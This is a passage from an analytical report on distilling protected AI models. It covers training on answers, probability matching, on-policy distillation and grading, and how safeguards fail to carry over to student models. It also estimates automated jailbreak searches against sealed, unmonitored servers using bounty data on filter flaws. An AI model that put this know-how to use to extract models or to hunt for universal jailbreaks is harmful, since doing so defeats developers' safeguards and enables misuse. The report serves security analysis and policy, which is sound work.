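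To match probabilities, the distiller needs an interface that returns them. The student and teacher also have to divide text into the same tokens, or the distiller needs a way to translate between the two sets of tokens. A student from another company's model family usually divides text differently.

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. This addresses a weakness of the first two methods, which is that the student studies only text that the teacher wrote. When the student later makes a mistake halfway through a proof, it is in a position that the teacher's proofs may never have covered. In on-policy distillation the distiller sends the student's own attempt to the teacher and obtains the probability that the teacher would have given to each token in it:

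loss = average over the student's texts of Σ [log q(token) − log p(token)]

In the example, at a temperature of 1, a student that writes "Sydney" gets a penalty of log 0.468 − log 0.117, or 1.38, and one that writes "Canberra" gets a penalty of −0.62, which is a reward. The average penalty, weighted by how often the student writes each word, is 0.45. This is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the two models swapped.

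The fourth way is to use the teacher as a grader for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task many times and training makes its better attempts more likely. The student writes several answers to a prompt, the teacher gives each a mark, and the update to the student's weights is proportional to:

(mark − average mark) × ∇ log q(answer)

where the second term is the direction in which the weights must move to make that answer more likely. If four answers get 9, 6, 6 and 3, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely, and the middle two have no effect. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek used Claude this way, having it grade answers against a written rubric.

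The student learns from the teacher's judgement but never imitates its text, so not everyone calls this distillation. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a way to improve a rival model without distillation. But *The Distillation Game* (2026) includes feedback on candidate solutions among the outputs from which others can build a training set, along with answers, reasoning, sequences of tool use and corrections of errors.

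| Method | What the teacher supplies | When the distiller queries it | Does text-only access suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on answers | Replies, with reasoning if visible | Once, before training | Yes |
| Matching probabilities | Probabilities of possible next tokens | Once, before training | No |
| On-policy distillation | Probabilities of tokens that the student wrote | Throughout training | No |
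| Grading | A mark for each of the student's answers | Throughout training | Yes |

### What an uncapped local teacher adds

A distiller who trains on the teacher's answers or stored probabilities can collect them all in advance and never use the teacher again. On-policy distillation and grading need the teacher throughout training, because the student changes as it trains and the teacher has to process the student's new attempts at every step.

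Grading a student's attempts need not take the teacher long. If the student makes eight attempts at each of 10,000 problems and goes through the set ten times, the teacher has 800,000 attempts to grade. At 200 tokens for each comment and mark, it would write 160 million tokens, which the assumed server could produce in under five hours. It would also have to read about 4 billion tokens if each attempt is 5,000 tokens long, but servers generally read text much faster than they write it.

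Having the teacher available whenever the training needs it, perhaps for weeks, matters more. On a hosted service, the run would send a steady stream of near-identical grading requests, the kind of traffic that Anthropic and OpenAI look for. A ban would stop the training until the distiller found another route. The holder of a sealed server at a disconnected site faces no such interruption, and can stop, change the rubric and start again as often as it likes.

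The advantage for on-policy distillation disappears if the interface returns only text. The distiller could try to estimate the probabilities by asking for the next token many times and counting the replies. A thousand samples would pin down the 11.7 percent for "Sydney" to within about one percentage point, but the distiller needs an estimate at every position in every text. At 864 million tokens a day, the server could cover 864,000 positions a day, or roughly 170 attempts of 5,000 tokens. An interface that reported probabilities for submitted text could provide them in one reading of each attempt. By leaving probabilities out, a developer can make on-policy distillation impractical without seeing any queries. Grading would still work, since a grade is just text.

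Both methods also need a fast connection between the teacher and the machines that train the student. At an air-gapped site, those machines would have to be inside the isolated network, or someone would have to carry text in and out at every step. An insider can copy a finished set of answers to a memory stick, but cannot easily run a training loop that way.

### How much ability the student gains

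The best-known 2023 study of the question was *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, in which Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models with up to 13 billion weights on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought the imitation models' answers were about as good as ChatGPT's. On harder tests, the models closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. They had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but much less of its accuracy. The paper concluded that a better starting model would help more than extra imitation data.

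Those students had learned mostly from short answers. In January 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek published R1, a model that writes out long reasoning, and six smaller open models. DeepSeek had fine-tuned the smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them R1's reasoning. The 32-billion-weight student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, against 79.8 percent for R1. DeepSeek did not compare the student with the same model before this fine-tuning, so the gain is unclear, but the same starting model reached 47.0 percent after reinforcement learning alone. The student had evidently learned a good deal more than style from R1, at least in mathematics.

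Ahmad and colleagues' results are more useful for this purpose because they include scores from before training. The table shows the percentage of problems that each student solved on three tests of software repair: SWE-bench Verified (500 human-checked Python problems), its multilingual version, and the harder SWE-bench Pro. Where they ran a student in two agent programs, the table gives the better of the two scores after training.

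| Student | Test | Before | After | Best of its teachers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Verified | 51.6 | 61.7 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3 Instruct | Verified | 22.0 | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | Verified | 22.0 | 55.3 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Multilingual | 33.5 | 57.1 | 80.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Pro | 28.4 | 36.8 | 55.4 |

Qwen3-Coder's headline result of 61.7 percent is a gain of only 10 points, because Qwen's developers had already trained it for coding. The two general-purpose versions gained over 30 points but still scored lower. Qwen3-Coder closed about a third of the gap to its stronger teacher on Verified and Pro, and half on the multilingual test. The multilingual gain is less certain, since the same student scored only 48.4 percent in the other agent program, where it sometimes got stuck in loops.

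Ahmad and colleagues also compared their model with Scale-SWE-Agent, another student that began as Qwen3 Instruct but trained on about 71,000 attempts instead of 24,000. It scored 64.0 percent on Verified, and theirs scored 56.0. On Pro, it failed most of the problems, and they could not get a meaningful score. More data seems to have made it better at Verified but not at the related Pro test, which is a milder form of what Gudibande and colleagues found.

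Comparing a student's scores before and after distillation does not show how much of the gain comes from the teacher, because any additional practice on well-chosen problems might help. The natural control is a student that trains on its own filtered answers. Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) ran this comparison for the AI company CTGT in *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*. On financial reasoning, a model trained on its own outputs scored the same as one trained on the outputs of a more capable Chinese model. This is one company's result in one field. If it held more widely, a strong teacher would matter mainly for problems that the student cannot solve alone in any number of tries.

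### Full reasoning or summaries

Developers of hosted models now show summaries instead of full reasoning traces, and a sealed system could do the same. This protects the model to the extent that training a student model on summaries works less well than training it on full traces.

The gap between the two scores would not show how much distillation achieved unless the students' starting scores were also known. Suppose that students trained on full reasoning scored 80 percent and students trained on summaries scored 72. Training on summaries would have added only 2 points if both groups had started at 70 percent, but 32 points, four fifths of the gain from full reasoning, if both had started at 40.

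Griot and colleagues measured such gaps with open models. They had other models shorten the teachers' traces to between 9 and 21 percent of their length, then trained students of four sizes on the full traces and on the shortened ones. Full traces gave the most accurate student in every comparison. With the fullest form of fine-tuning and the same teacher (gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI), the differences were:

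| Student | Full traces | Shortened traces (better of two versions) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.6% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.4% | 67.1% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 84.4% | 77.6% |

Students trained on answers without reasoning did worse. With a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training only a small set of added weights, the best answer-only student reached 78.1 percent, while the same student reached 86.2 percent when trained on full traces. Fuller fine-tuning on answers alone was unstable, and some of those students stopped producing usable answers.

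Javaheri and colleagues think that comparisons of this kind measure the student too early, because a serious distiller would go on to use reinforcement learning, which may close the gap. In their tests on mathematics problems, reinforcement learning alone beat distillation alone in almost every case, and distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. They think distillation broadens the range of problems the student can solve at least once in many tries, and reinforcement learning then makes it solve them reliably on the first try.

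They then compared students trained on full traces with students trained only on what a summary and a final answer reveal. The second group was behind after distillation but about level after reinforcement learning. This result held for an open teacher, and for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. They had no full traces from Gemini Flash 3.6 for comparison. They reported the findings to the three companies before publishing.

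Javaheri and colleagues also tested a technique that deliberately alters a teacher's outputs to make them poor training data. It damaged the student after distillation, but reinforcement learning largely removed the damage, even at a setting that cut the teacher's own performance by 30 percent. The damage lasted only at a setting that cut the teacher's performance by 86 percent.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 2026), by contrast, argues for protecting exact reasoning traces. In its experiment, as O’Shei summarises it, student models learned coding and defensive security work. Those trained on exact traces did better than those trained on high-level summaries, both after fine-tuning and after light reinforcement learning.

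The two results may be compatible. Light reinforcement learning may leave a gap that longer training would close, and long security tasks may depend more on the details of the reasoning than mathematics problems do. The student models in the Oxford study were also small, with at most 3 billion weights, and Javaheri and colleagues acknowledge that larger models may behave differently. However, OpenAI relies on hidden reasoning to protect its models from distillation, so it has an interest in finding that this works. On present evidence, withholding the trace probably lowers the student's score by several points if the distiller can only fine-tune, and by less if it can do a lot of reinforcement learning, so the best-equipped recipients would lose the least.

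### The student's own computing power

On a hosted service or a sealed server, someone else's model generates the outputs, but the distiller has to train the student. The distiller cannot use a sealed server's GPUs for this, even if the recipient owns them, because a server restarted with a training program would fail attestation and lose access to the teacher.

A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic for one pass of fine-tuning at:

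operations = 6 × active weights × training tokens

The estimates below assume eight GPUs that each sustain 400 trillion operations a second, around 40 percent of an H100's rated speed.

| Active weights in the student | 4 billion tokens (800,000 traces) | 32 billion tokens (16 million exchanges) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 6 hours | 2 days |
| 30 billion | 2.6 days | 21 days |
| 300 billion | 26 days | 7 months |

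These are lower bounds because they leave out the prompts, the files that an agent reads, and any repeat runs when the first attempt fails. A student with 300 billion active weights would not fit on eight GPUs for full training anyway, because training needs several times as much memory as running the model.

Shortening the traces reduces this somewhat. In experiments by Griot and colleagues, shorter traces cut the training text to 12–30 percent of its original size and made training 2 to 7.6 times faster. The best resulting student kept 96 percent of the accuracy.

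Reinforcement learning takes much more compute, because the student has to write many answers to every problem to learn from them. Javaheri and colleagues call it the most compute-intensive part of training after pretraining. Even with time on Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer, they had enough compute to use it only for students of up to 3 billion weights.

Pretraining costs far more still. It is the first and longest stage, in which a model learns language and general knowledge from a vast body of text. Distillers avoid this cost by starting from an open model, but the student then inherits that model's size and gaps in knowledge, and training on a few billion tokens of the teacher's reasoning will not fill all of those gaps. In Griot and colleagues' experiments, scores varied more with the choice of student than with the form of the traces. With the same full traces from the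 same teacher, a student with 0.8 billion weights reached 57.7 percent and one with 9 billion reached 86.6 percent.

### How far distillation explains Chinese progress

The largest reported distillers are Chinese developers, so their models should be good evidence of what the method can do, but people disagree about how to interpret that evidence. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that these companies' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. CNAS argues that distillation helps China remain an even faster follower.

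*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an article in the AI research newsletter Interconnects, is more sceptical and argues that the benefits are uneven. It says a company that has not yet built its own training process for a skill can gain a lot very quickly by copying the leading model in that area. But most distillation, according to the article, is the duller work of using a model to process and refine data the company already has, and several companies' models can do that.

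The measurements above fit this second account fairly well. On SWE-bench Verified, the two general-purpose students gained over three times as much as the one that Qwen's developers had already trained for coding, and all three remained well behind their teachers. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning did better than either alone, and Javaheri and colleagues note that DeepSeek went through three rounds of this sequence with its own models' data. Answers from a foreign model could replace one of the inputs to this process and save time, but the company still had to supply the reinforcement learning, the engineers and the chips.

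None of these experiments used student models as large as the Chinese flagship models, so the question remains open, though time may help answer it. If distillation is as important as Anthropic believes, and if Anthropic has really cut the data that distillers harvest by 90 percent or more and other companies manage something similar, Chinese models should fall further behind over the following year. New limits on Chinese companies' access to chips would make the result hard to interpret, because they would also slow those companies down.

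Anthropic argues for export controls partly on the grounds that extraction at scale needs advanced chips. This is true of training the student and of any reinforcement learning afterwards. Collecting the answers takes the distiller hardly any computing power, because the teacher runs on the developer's machines.

### Which recipients could do this at scale

A sealed server gives its buyer access to the model, but distillation also requires computing power and expertise. A hospital or mid-sized bank that buys one server probably has no large cluster and nobody who has run reinforcement learning. It could rent eight GPUs for a few days and train a small student for a single task, such as sorting its own documents. The student might do that task nearly as well as the teacher. This might save the buyer some money, but the student would not compete with the developer's model.

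The recipients who could distil at scale are organisations that already train models: an AI developer buying through a front, a large technology company, or a government with a national computing centre and the staff to use it. They could keep the teacher and the training cluster on the same network, use the teacher as a grader for months, and make up for withheld reasoning with reinforcement learning. If the interface exposed token probabilities, they could also use on-policy distillation. There are few such organisations, so the teacher's developer could identify most of them before a sale, unless they bought through a front.

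Such an organisation would also need a reason to prefer a sealed teacher to an open one. In Ahmad and colleagues' comparison, the open MiniMax-M2.5 solved 80.2 percent of the problems on SWE-bench Verified, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 80.9 percent. A distiller that wanted only that skill could run MiniMax-M2.5 on its own machines and see its full reasoning and every token probability. The sealed model is worth copying only where it is clearly better than the best open models, so the developer takes the greatest risk when it ships its newest and strongest model.

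Insiders and intruders are mostly limited to training on answers. With the 800,000 traces from the earlier example, one of them could train a student with 30 billion active weights on eight rented GPUs in a few days. Without reinforcement learning, the student would probably be a capable specialist but much weaker than its teacher. An intruder who worked for an AI developer could pass the same traces to their employer, which would have the resources to do much more with them.

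## What happens to safeguards when a model is distilled

Most of what stops people from misusing a hosted model is outside the model. Separate filter programs read the prompts and answers, and the developer checks who holds each account and bans people who abuse it. None of these safeguards are in the text that a distiller collects, so the student does not get them. Refusal training does change the teacher's weights, but a student can copy only the refusals that appear in its training data. Someone collecting solutions to programming problems will see few refusals and will probably discard them as failed answers.

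The student usually starts as an open model whose developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests. Distillation can weaken that training even if every example is harmless. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that students from several model families got better at their tasks but also became more likely to comply with harmful requests. Part of the cause was the prompt template, the fixed text that software wraps around each user's message. The size of the effect is uncertain because the experiments used only a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, and other models judged which answers were harmful.

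Putting refusals into the training data may not be enough to prevent this. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports experiments meant to pass a teacher's resistance to jailbreaks on to its students, but the students became less safe. Jailbreaks had worked on the teacher, OpenAI's o1-mini, only 3.1 percent of the time. The paper attributes the decline to the students learning the surface of the teacher's responses without the principle behind them, and forgetting some of their earlier safety training.

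A student model might inherit its teacher's caution without anyone training for it. Researchers found in 2025 that a student can pick up a teacher's altered behaviour from training data unrelated to that behaviour, which they called subliminal learning. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) follows this up with teachers whose refusals had been deliberately weakened, so it covers the spread of unsafe behaviour, not caution. It also notes that evaluations of distilled models usually test abilities and do not check whether safety training carried over.

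The student's maker can add safeguards of its own, and will add the ones it wants. Anthropic saw DeepSeek asking Claude for censorship-safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from those subjects. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the original's safeguards. By September it claimed that safeguards "do not transfer". The earlier wording fits the evidence better, since some refusals can transfer if the distiller keeps them in the training data.

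### Zhipu and the cyber skills of GLM-5.3

The best-documented case of a company seeking a specific dangerous skill is Zhipu's pursuit of hacking skills. After giving up on Claude Fable, Zhipu switched to less protected models. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers turned public collections of software vulnerabilities into hacking puzzles for those models to solve or grade, before the company released its own model, GLM-5.3.

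Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 could build complete working exploits without help, as Claude Mythos Preview had done five months earlier. Zhipu published GLM-5.3's weights, while Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders.

It is much less clear how much of this skill came from distillation. On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu writes that the model has the same base as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, that every gain came from post-training (all the training after the first, general stage), and that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected" as this training grew. That is compatible with Anthropic's account, because fine-tuning on another model's answers is a form of post-training. But CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged that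 GLM-5.2, released in June, already matched the cyber abilities of Opus 4.6, released in February. Nobody outside Zhipu can compare GLM-5.3 with a version trained without the American models' answers, so Anthropic's evidence shows what Zhipu attempted more clearly than what it gained.

The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking or sensitive biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish its hacking benchmark. For GLM-5.3, Zhipu said it had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks, as Baptista and Chen report. Fasano and colleagues then got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques, none of which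 worked on Claude with its safeguards in place. Anthropic, which makes Claude, competes with Zhipu, but SaferAI's results for GLM-5.2 also suggest weak safeguards.

Zhipu, rather than distillation itself, is mostly responsible for these weaknesses. A company could distil a model and still protect its hosted version well. But if it also publishes the weights, the screening and monitoring stay on its servers, and anyone who downloads the model can train the refusals out of it.

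### Hazardous skill from harmless answers

A teacher that refuses every dangerous request can still produce a student that is better at dangerous tasks. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) tested this in one hazardous scientific field by fine-tuning open models on a safeguarded model's answers to harmless questions. The students became noticeably better at hazardous tasks that the teacher would have refused, because they learned general competence in the neighbouring science and some of it carried over.

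Their measure is the "performance gap recovered", the share of the distance between student and teacher that the training closes:

gap recovered = (student after − student before) / (teacher − student before)

Suppose a student scores 2 out of 10 on a set of tasks before training and 4 afterwards, while the teacher scores 7 without its safeguards. The student has recovered (4 − 2) / (7 − 2), or 40 percent, of the gap. A result of 0 percent means that training did not improve the student's score, and 100 percent means that the student matched the teacher.

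| Training data | Gap recovered |
|---|---|
| Harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best student (70 billion weights) | 38.8% |
| The same answers, smallest student (8 billion weights) | 24.7% |
| Harmless answers from the newer Claude 4 Opus, best student | 71.1% |
| A second set of harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best student | 33.7% |
| Harmful answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, best student | 50.9% |

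The last two rows show the effect of the safeguards. When limited to harmless answers, the student gained about a third less than it would have from harmful ones. This reduction is meaningful, but moving to a newer teacher more than made up for it.

Kaunismaa and colleagues measured the 71.1 percent against the older teacher, even when a newer teacher trained the student. In the invented example, suppose a newer teacher scores 9 and lifts the student to 5.5. The student has recovered 70 percent of the gap to the old teacher but only half of the gap to the new one. One outlier also raises the average. On one of the eight tasks, the student overtook the old teacher and recovered about 180 percent of the gap. If the 71.1 percent is a plain average, the other seven tasks average about 55 percent.

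More data also helped on some tasks, where the student was still improving at 10,000 examples, but on others it stopped improving after 500. Students trained on their own answers or on textbooks gained little or got worse, so the teacher's answers provided something they could not easily get elsewhere. But in the financial reasoning tests described earlier, a model did as well when trained on its own answers as on a stronger model's. The difference may be that these open models had too little scientific knowledge to benefit from their own answers.

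### How far to trust the result

A language model graded each answer by comparing it with reference answers that other models had written. Human experts checked its grading on 120 pairs of answers from four of the eight tasks, and it agreed with them 88 percent of the time about which answer was better. Always choosing the longer answer would have matched their judgment 72 percent of the time, which makes the 88 percent less impressive and is why Kaunismaa and colleagues controlled for length.

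They also planted errors in good answers to test the marker, which lowered its score for about half of them. The missed errors matter because a single error can ruin the whole attempt in this field. A weaker model probably makes more such errors than a stronger one, so the marker may overstate the students' performance. An older method, which counts technical keywords, caught only about a tenth of the planted errors and put the best student's gain at 61.5 percent instead of 38.8. The students do seem to have gained, but the measured size of the gain depends on the marker and the method.

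The scores cover only eight tasks in one field, and they measure the quality of written answers, not whether a person could carry them out. The training also damaged some of the student's knowledge. The share of its answers that gave a correct method fell from 23 percent to zero on one task, though it rose from zero to 11 percent on another.

The gain also fell sharply as the subject of the teacher's answers moved further from the harmful one. Answers from the closest harmless subject recovered 33.7 percent of the gap and answers from another nearby subject 28.6 percent, while four more distant subjects recovered between 7 and 17 percent. This is evidence that the students learned more than the teacher's confident style, since the distant answers had much the same style. It is also evidence against the broadest reading of the study, that any answers from a strong model would make a student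 dangerous. Anthropic comes close to that reading, reporting that in its own research distilled models gained dangerous biological and hacking abilities even when the harvested exchanges contained little about those subjects, but it gives no figures. The distillers it describes were after long reasoning traces, which may carry over to other subjects more than the short answers in this study.

The student models Kaunismaa and colleagues used were open models that other people had already altered to never refuse. The study therefore measures only skill, not whether refusals survive distillation. This is still a reasonable picture of the threat, since such models are free to download and someone with bad intentions would use one.

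### What a defender can do without seeing the queries

This kind of distillation is hard to spot even on a hosted service, because every question and answer looks innocent. The main training set held under 10 million tokens, which the sealed server assumed earlier would generate in about 16 minutes, so a cap on queries would have to be very tight to prevent this. A few thousand ordinary science questions would also hardly stand out on a hosted service. The developer therefore loses less by not seeing the queries here than it does against a campaign of millions of exchanges, though it still loses the chance to notice that the person asking has no good reason to.

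Kaunismaa and colleagues suggest vetting users before giving them access to advanced scientific help. A developer can do this before delivering a sealed machine, but as with other identity checks, it covers the organisation and not each member of staff. Anthropic concluded that safe access to advanced biology help requires both evidence that the user and institution are legitimate and some retained record of what they ask. It had found state-linked researchers abusing zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer stores no prompts. With a disconnected sealed server, the developer never even receives the prompts, so a developer that accepts Anthropic's conclusion should not ship its strongest biology model that way.

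Another option is to make the model refuse a whole subject, including harmless questions. The refusals can be trained into the weights or enforced by a filter in the enclave, so this too works even if the developer can't see queries. The steep fall in gains with distance is encouraging because it suggests that a developer would need to block only a narrow band of science.

The band may be hard to draw in practice. Kaunismaa and colleagues tried one set of harmless questions on a version of Claude with a strict filter, and it refused 99.92 percent of them. They still got about the same gain as from an unfiltered model by using other harmless answers that the filter allowed. The filter made the model nearly useless for honest work in the subject and did not prevent the harm.

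Sealed deployment helps this approach in one way, because the developer knows who each machine is for. It could ship a bank a model that refuses the whole subject, and the bank would lose almost nothing. For customers who need the subject, such as research laboratories, the developer has to rely on vetting instead.

The makers of open models could help by testing, before they publish, how much a model gains from training on a strong teacher's answers. This depends on companies that may not care to cooperate, and the results would go out of date, because Kaunismaa and colleagues found that the same open model gained more with each new teacher that Anthropic or OpenAI released.

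According to the same paper, AI companies' published safety frameworks mostly overlook the problem. They cover attacks on the model's interface and theft of its weights, but not the use of its ordinary answers to train someone else's model. Sealing likewise protects the weights from theft but doesn't address this use of the answers.

### A copy that outlasts the seal

A sealed model can be set to expire. Google's connected server stops if attestation lapses for more than half an hour, and a developer could decline to renew the permission of a customer it no longer trusted. Neither step affects a student that the customer has already trained, because the student's weights are ordinary files with no attestation and no key to withdraw. If the customer publishes them, the developer would have to get every downloaded copy deleted to withdraw the student, and it has no way to find out who has one.

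The student may also become more dangerous after the teacher is gone, since its owner can fine-tune it again on a newer model's answers. If the student's maker later fixes a weakness, only people who install the update will get the fix, and the people who pose the risk will not install it.

How much this permanence matters depends on the skill. Hacking ability loses some of its value as defenders repair the flaws it can find. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before models of similar ability became widely available. A seal that delays copying by a few months could be worth having just for the time it gives defenders. A delay is worth less where there is no equivalent of a software patch, as with much of the science that worries developers most. A student model that has learned something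 hazardous in one of those fields does not become less hazardous over time.

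## Searching for jailbreaks when no one is watching

Training a student model takes chips, time and people who know how to do it. A recipient that only wants harmful help from the sealed model itself can instead look for a jailbreak, an input that gets past the model's safeguards. The search may be long, but the result is usually just text that anyone can pass on.

### What the searcher is looking for

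*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) sorts jailbreaks by how much they unlock. A minor jailbreak gets answers to requests that the filters block only as a precaution. A narrow harmful one unlocks a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a universal jailbreak as one that in effect removes all of the model's safeguards, at least within one subject.

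Developers worry most about universal jailbreaks because the projects they fear, such as making a chemical weapon, have many steps. A single lucky answer is much less useful than a universal jailbreak to someone without training, who needs reliable help with nearly every step and cannot tell a wrong answer from a right one.

In an automated jailbreak search, a program generally tries an input, scores the answer, and repeats until an answer scores high enough. A developer that hosts the model can stop the search by closing the account. At a disconnected site, the developer can't do this, so the search has to get past only the refusal training in the weights and any filters the developer has put inside the enclave.

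### Counting attempts

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance p of working, whatever happened to the ones before it. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 100,000, then 1,000 attempts give a 1 percent chance of at least one success. About 69,000 attempts give a 50 percent chance, and about 300,000 give 95 percent.

On a hosted service that bans an account after 20 flagged attempts, 69,000 attempts would use up about 3,500 accounts. The threshold of 20 is an assumption, but it could be practical for a developer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that Anthropic's newer filters refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, an innocent user would have to send about 40,000 requests, on average, to be refused 20 times.

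The sealed server assumed earlier generates 10,000 tokens a second. At 500 tokens an attempt, it can answer 20 attempts a second, or 69,000 in just under an hour. The table gives the same calculation for other values of p.

| Chance per attempt | Attempts for an even chance | Hosted accounts used up | Time on the sealed server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 693 | 35 | 35 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 69,000 | 3,500 | 58 minutes |
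| 1 in 10 million | 6.9 million | 350,000 | 4 days |

The hour-long search would generate about 35 million tokens, or 4 percent of what the server can produce in a day. Usage totals like those Google's connected server exports would probably not reveal the search.

For some attackers the difference is smaller than the table suggests. According to Anthropic, Alibaba was already using more than 3,500 accounts to harvest answers from Claude, so a company like that could do what the middle row describes on a hosted service too. The sealed server makes the most difference to individuals or small groups that could never collect thousands of accounts.

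### Where the simple model goes wrong

Real attempts are not independent. Thousands of small variations on one idea tend to fail together, because whatever stops the first will usually stop the rest. A probability model that assumes independence therefore overstates what volume alone can do. But a skilled searcher learns from each failure and improves later attempts, so the same model understates their chance of success.

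For some requests p may be zero. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the safeguards stop every attempt the searcher can make, and a 50 percent chance that each attempt has a 2 in 100,000 chance of working. The average is still 1 in 100,000. But 69,000 attempts now give about a 37 percent chance of success instead of 50, and 300,000 attempts give just under 50 percent instead of 95, with no further attempts able to raise it above 50.

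In practice, some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others. Sharma's team asked testers to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. More than 30 of the testers' reports contained a reasonably detailed answer to the easiest question, but only four contained one to the hardest.

The searcher also has to recognise success, which may be the hardest part. If a program scores the answers and wrongly passes 1 in 1,000 failures, 69,000 attempts would leave the searcher with about 69 false successes and, on average, 0.7 real ones. An expert could read these answers in an afternoon and pick out any real success, but novices, whom a jailbreak would help most, could not.

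Even professionals can misjudge whether a jailbreak has worked. Sharma and colleagues found that their most successful testers had mainly exploited the scoring system, which rewarded long, technically detailed answers, so many high-scoring answers were probably much less useful than they looked. SecurityWeek reported that a hacker announced a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 soon after its release in June 2026, and that Anthropic said the jailbreak was not real.

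Someone seeking hacking help can run the attack code a model writes and see whether it works, as with anything else a computer can check. Unlimited attempts are therefore probably more useful to them than to someone seeking help with a weapon that they would have to build to test.

A jailbreak can also make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4 and tested it on a set of graduate-level science questions. It scored 74.2 percent normally, 49 percent under one jailbreak and 32.3 percent under the other. Someone with unlimited attempts can discard jailbreaks that lower the model's performance and keep searching, but someone with few accounts may not be able to.

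### What Anthropic's testers found

Sharma's team ran the first large public test of this kind, on Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by two filters, one checking the prompts and the other the answers. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and paid $95,000 in total. About 183 active participants together spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the test (uncertainty range about 3,200 to 7,400). None of their 113 reports showed the guarded model answering all ten questions with even half the detail of a model without safeguards.

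Bans contributed little to this result. Anthropic counted testers as active only if the filters had blocked them at least three times, so a block evidently did not end a tester's access. Testers were also told which of their answers had passed, which real attackers would not know. However, the result depended on filters so strict that they would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary Claude traffic, which is too much for a commercial model.

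The same study shows how much of the work the filters did. The team took a sample of the testers' attempts and replayed them against different versions of the system:

| Version | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No safety training and no filters | 16% |
| Safety training only | 14% |
| Safety training and the prompt filter | 2% |
| Safety training and both filters | 0.5% |

Refusal training, the one safeguard that always comes with the weights, made little difference to these attempts. A sealed copy of that model without the filters would have been nearly 30 times easier to jailbreak than the hosted version. The sample may exaggerate this because the testers knew about the filters and often reworded their questions to seem harmless.

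Cunningham's team later tested four generations of the filters with similar bounties. They counted a flaw as high-risk if one attack got answers to more than five of eight target questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The last column is an estimate for the assumed sealed server, again at 500 tokens per attempt.

| Filters | Attempts | High-risk flaws | Attempts per flaw | Server time per flaw |
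|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older pair of filters | 695,000 | 13 | 53,000 | 45 minutes |
| One filter that reads prompt and answer together | 226,000 | 2 | 113,000 | 1.6 hours |
| Cheap filter that passes suspicious cases to a stronger one | 569,000 | 5 | 114,000 | 1.6 hours |
| Production version | 198,000 | 1 | 198,000 | 2.8 hours |

These rates are close to the 1 in 100,000 in the example. The improvement in the last row is less certain than it looks, because it is based on one flaw. If the production version had been no better than the oldest filters, 198,000 attempts would have found between three and four flaws on average, but would still have found one or none about 12 percent of the time. The statistical range for one flaw in 198,000 attempts is about 1 in 36,000 to 1 in 8 million.

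Breaking the production version would probably take more than an afternoon, even with a sealed server. The testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on those 198,000 attempts, and the one that worked took its finder 30 hours. They were thinking about what to try, and a faster server does not speed that up. A sealed server removes the wait for an answer and the risk of losing an account, but neither was holding these testers back.

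Other AI models can do some of the work of developing attacks, as they did for some of the testers in Sharma's study. The bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the third system in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that experts outside the programme found one, with substantial effort and automated tools. Making many attempts helps a searcher more when they have such tools, so the server time in the table will become a better guide as the tools improve.

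### What the UK AI Security Institute found

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, is less hopeful about the same defences. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, stated that AISI's experts had found universal jailbreaks in every system they had tested. The jailbreaks were taking longer to find, at least for biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find one in one system, and more than seven hours in another released six months later.

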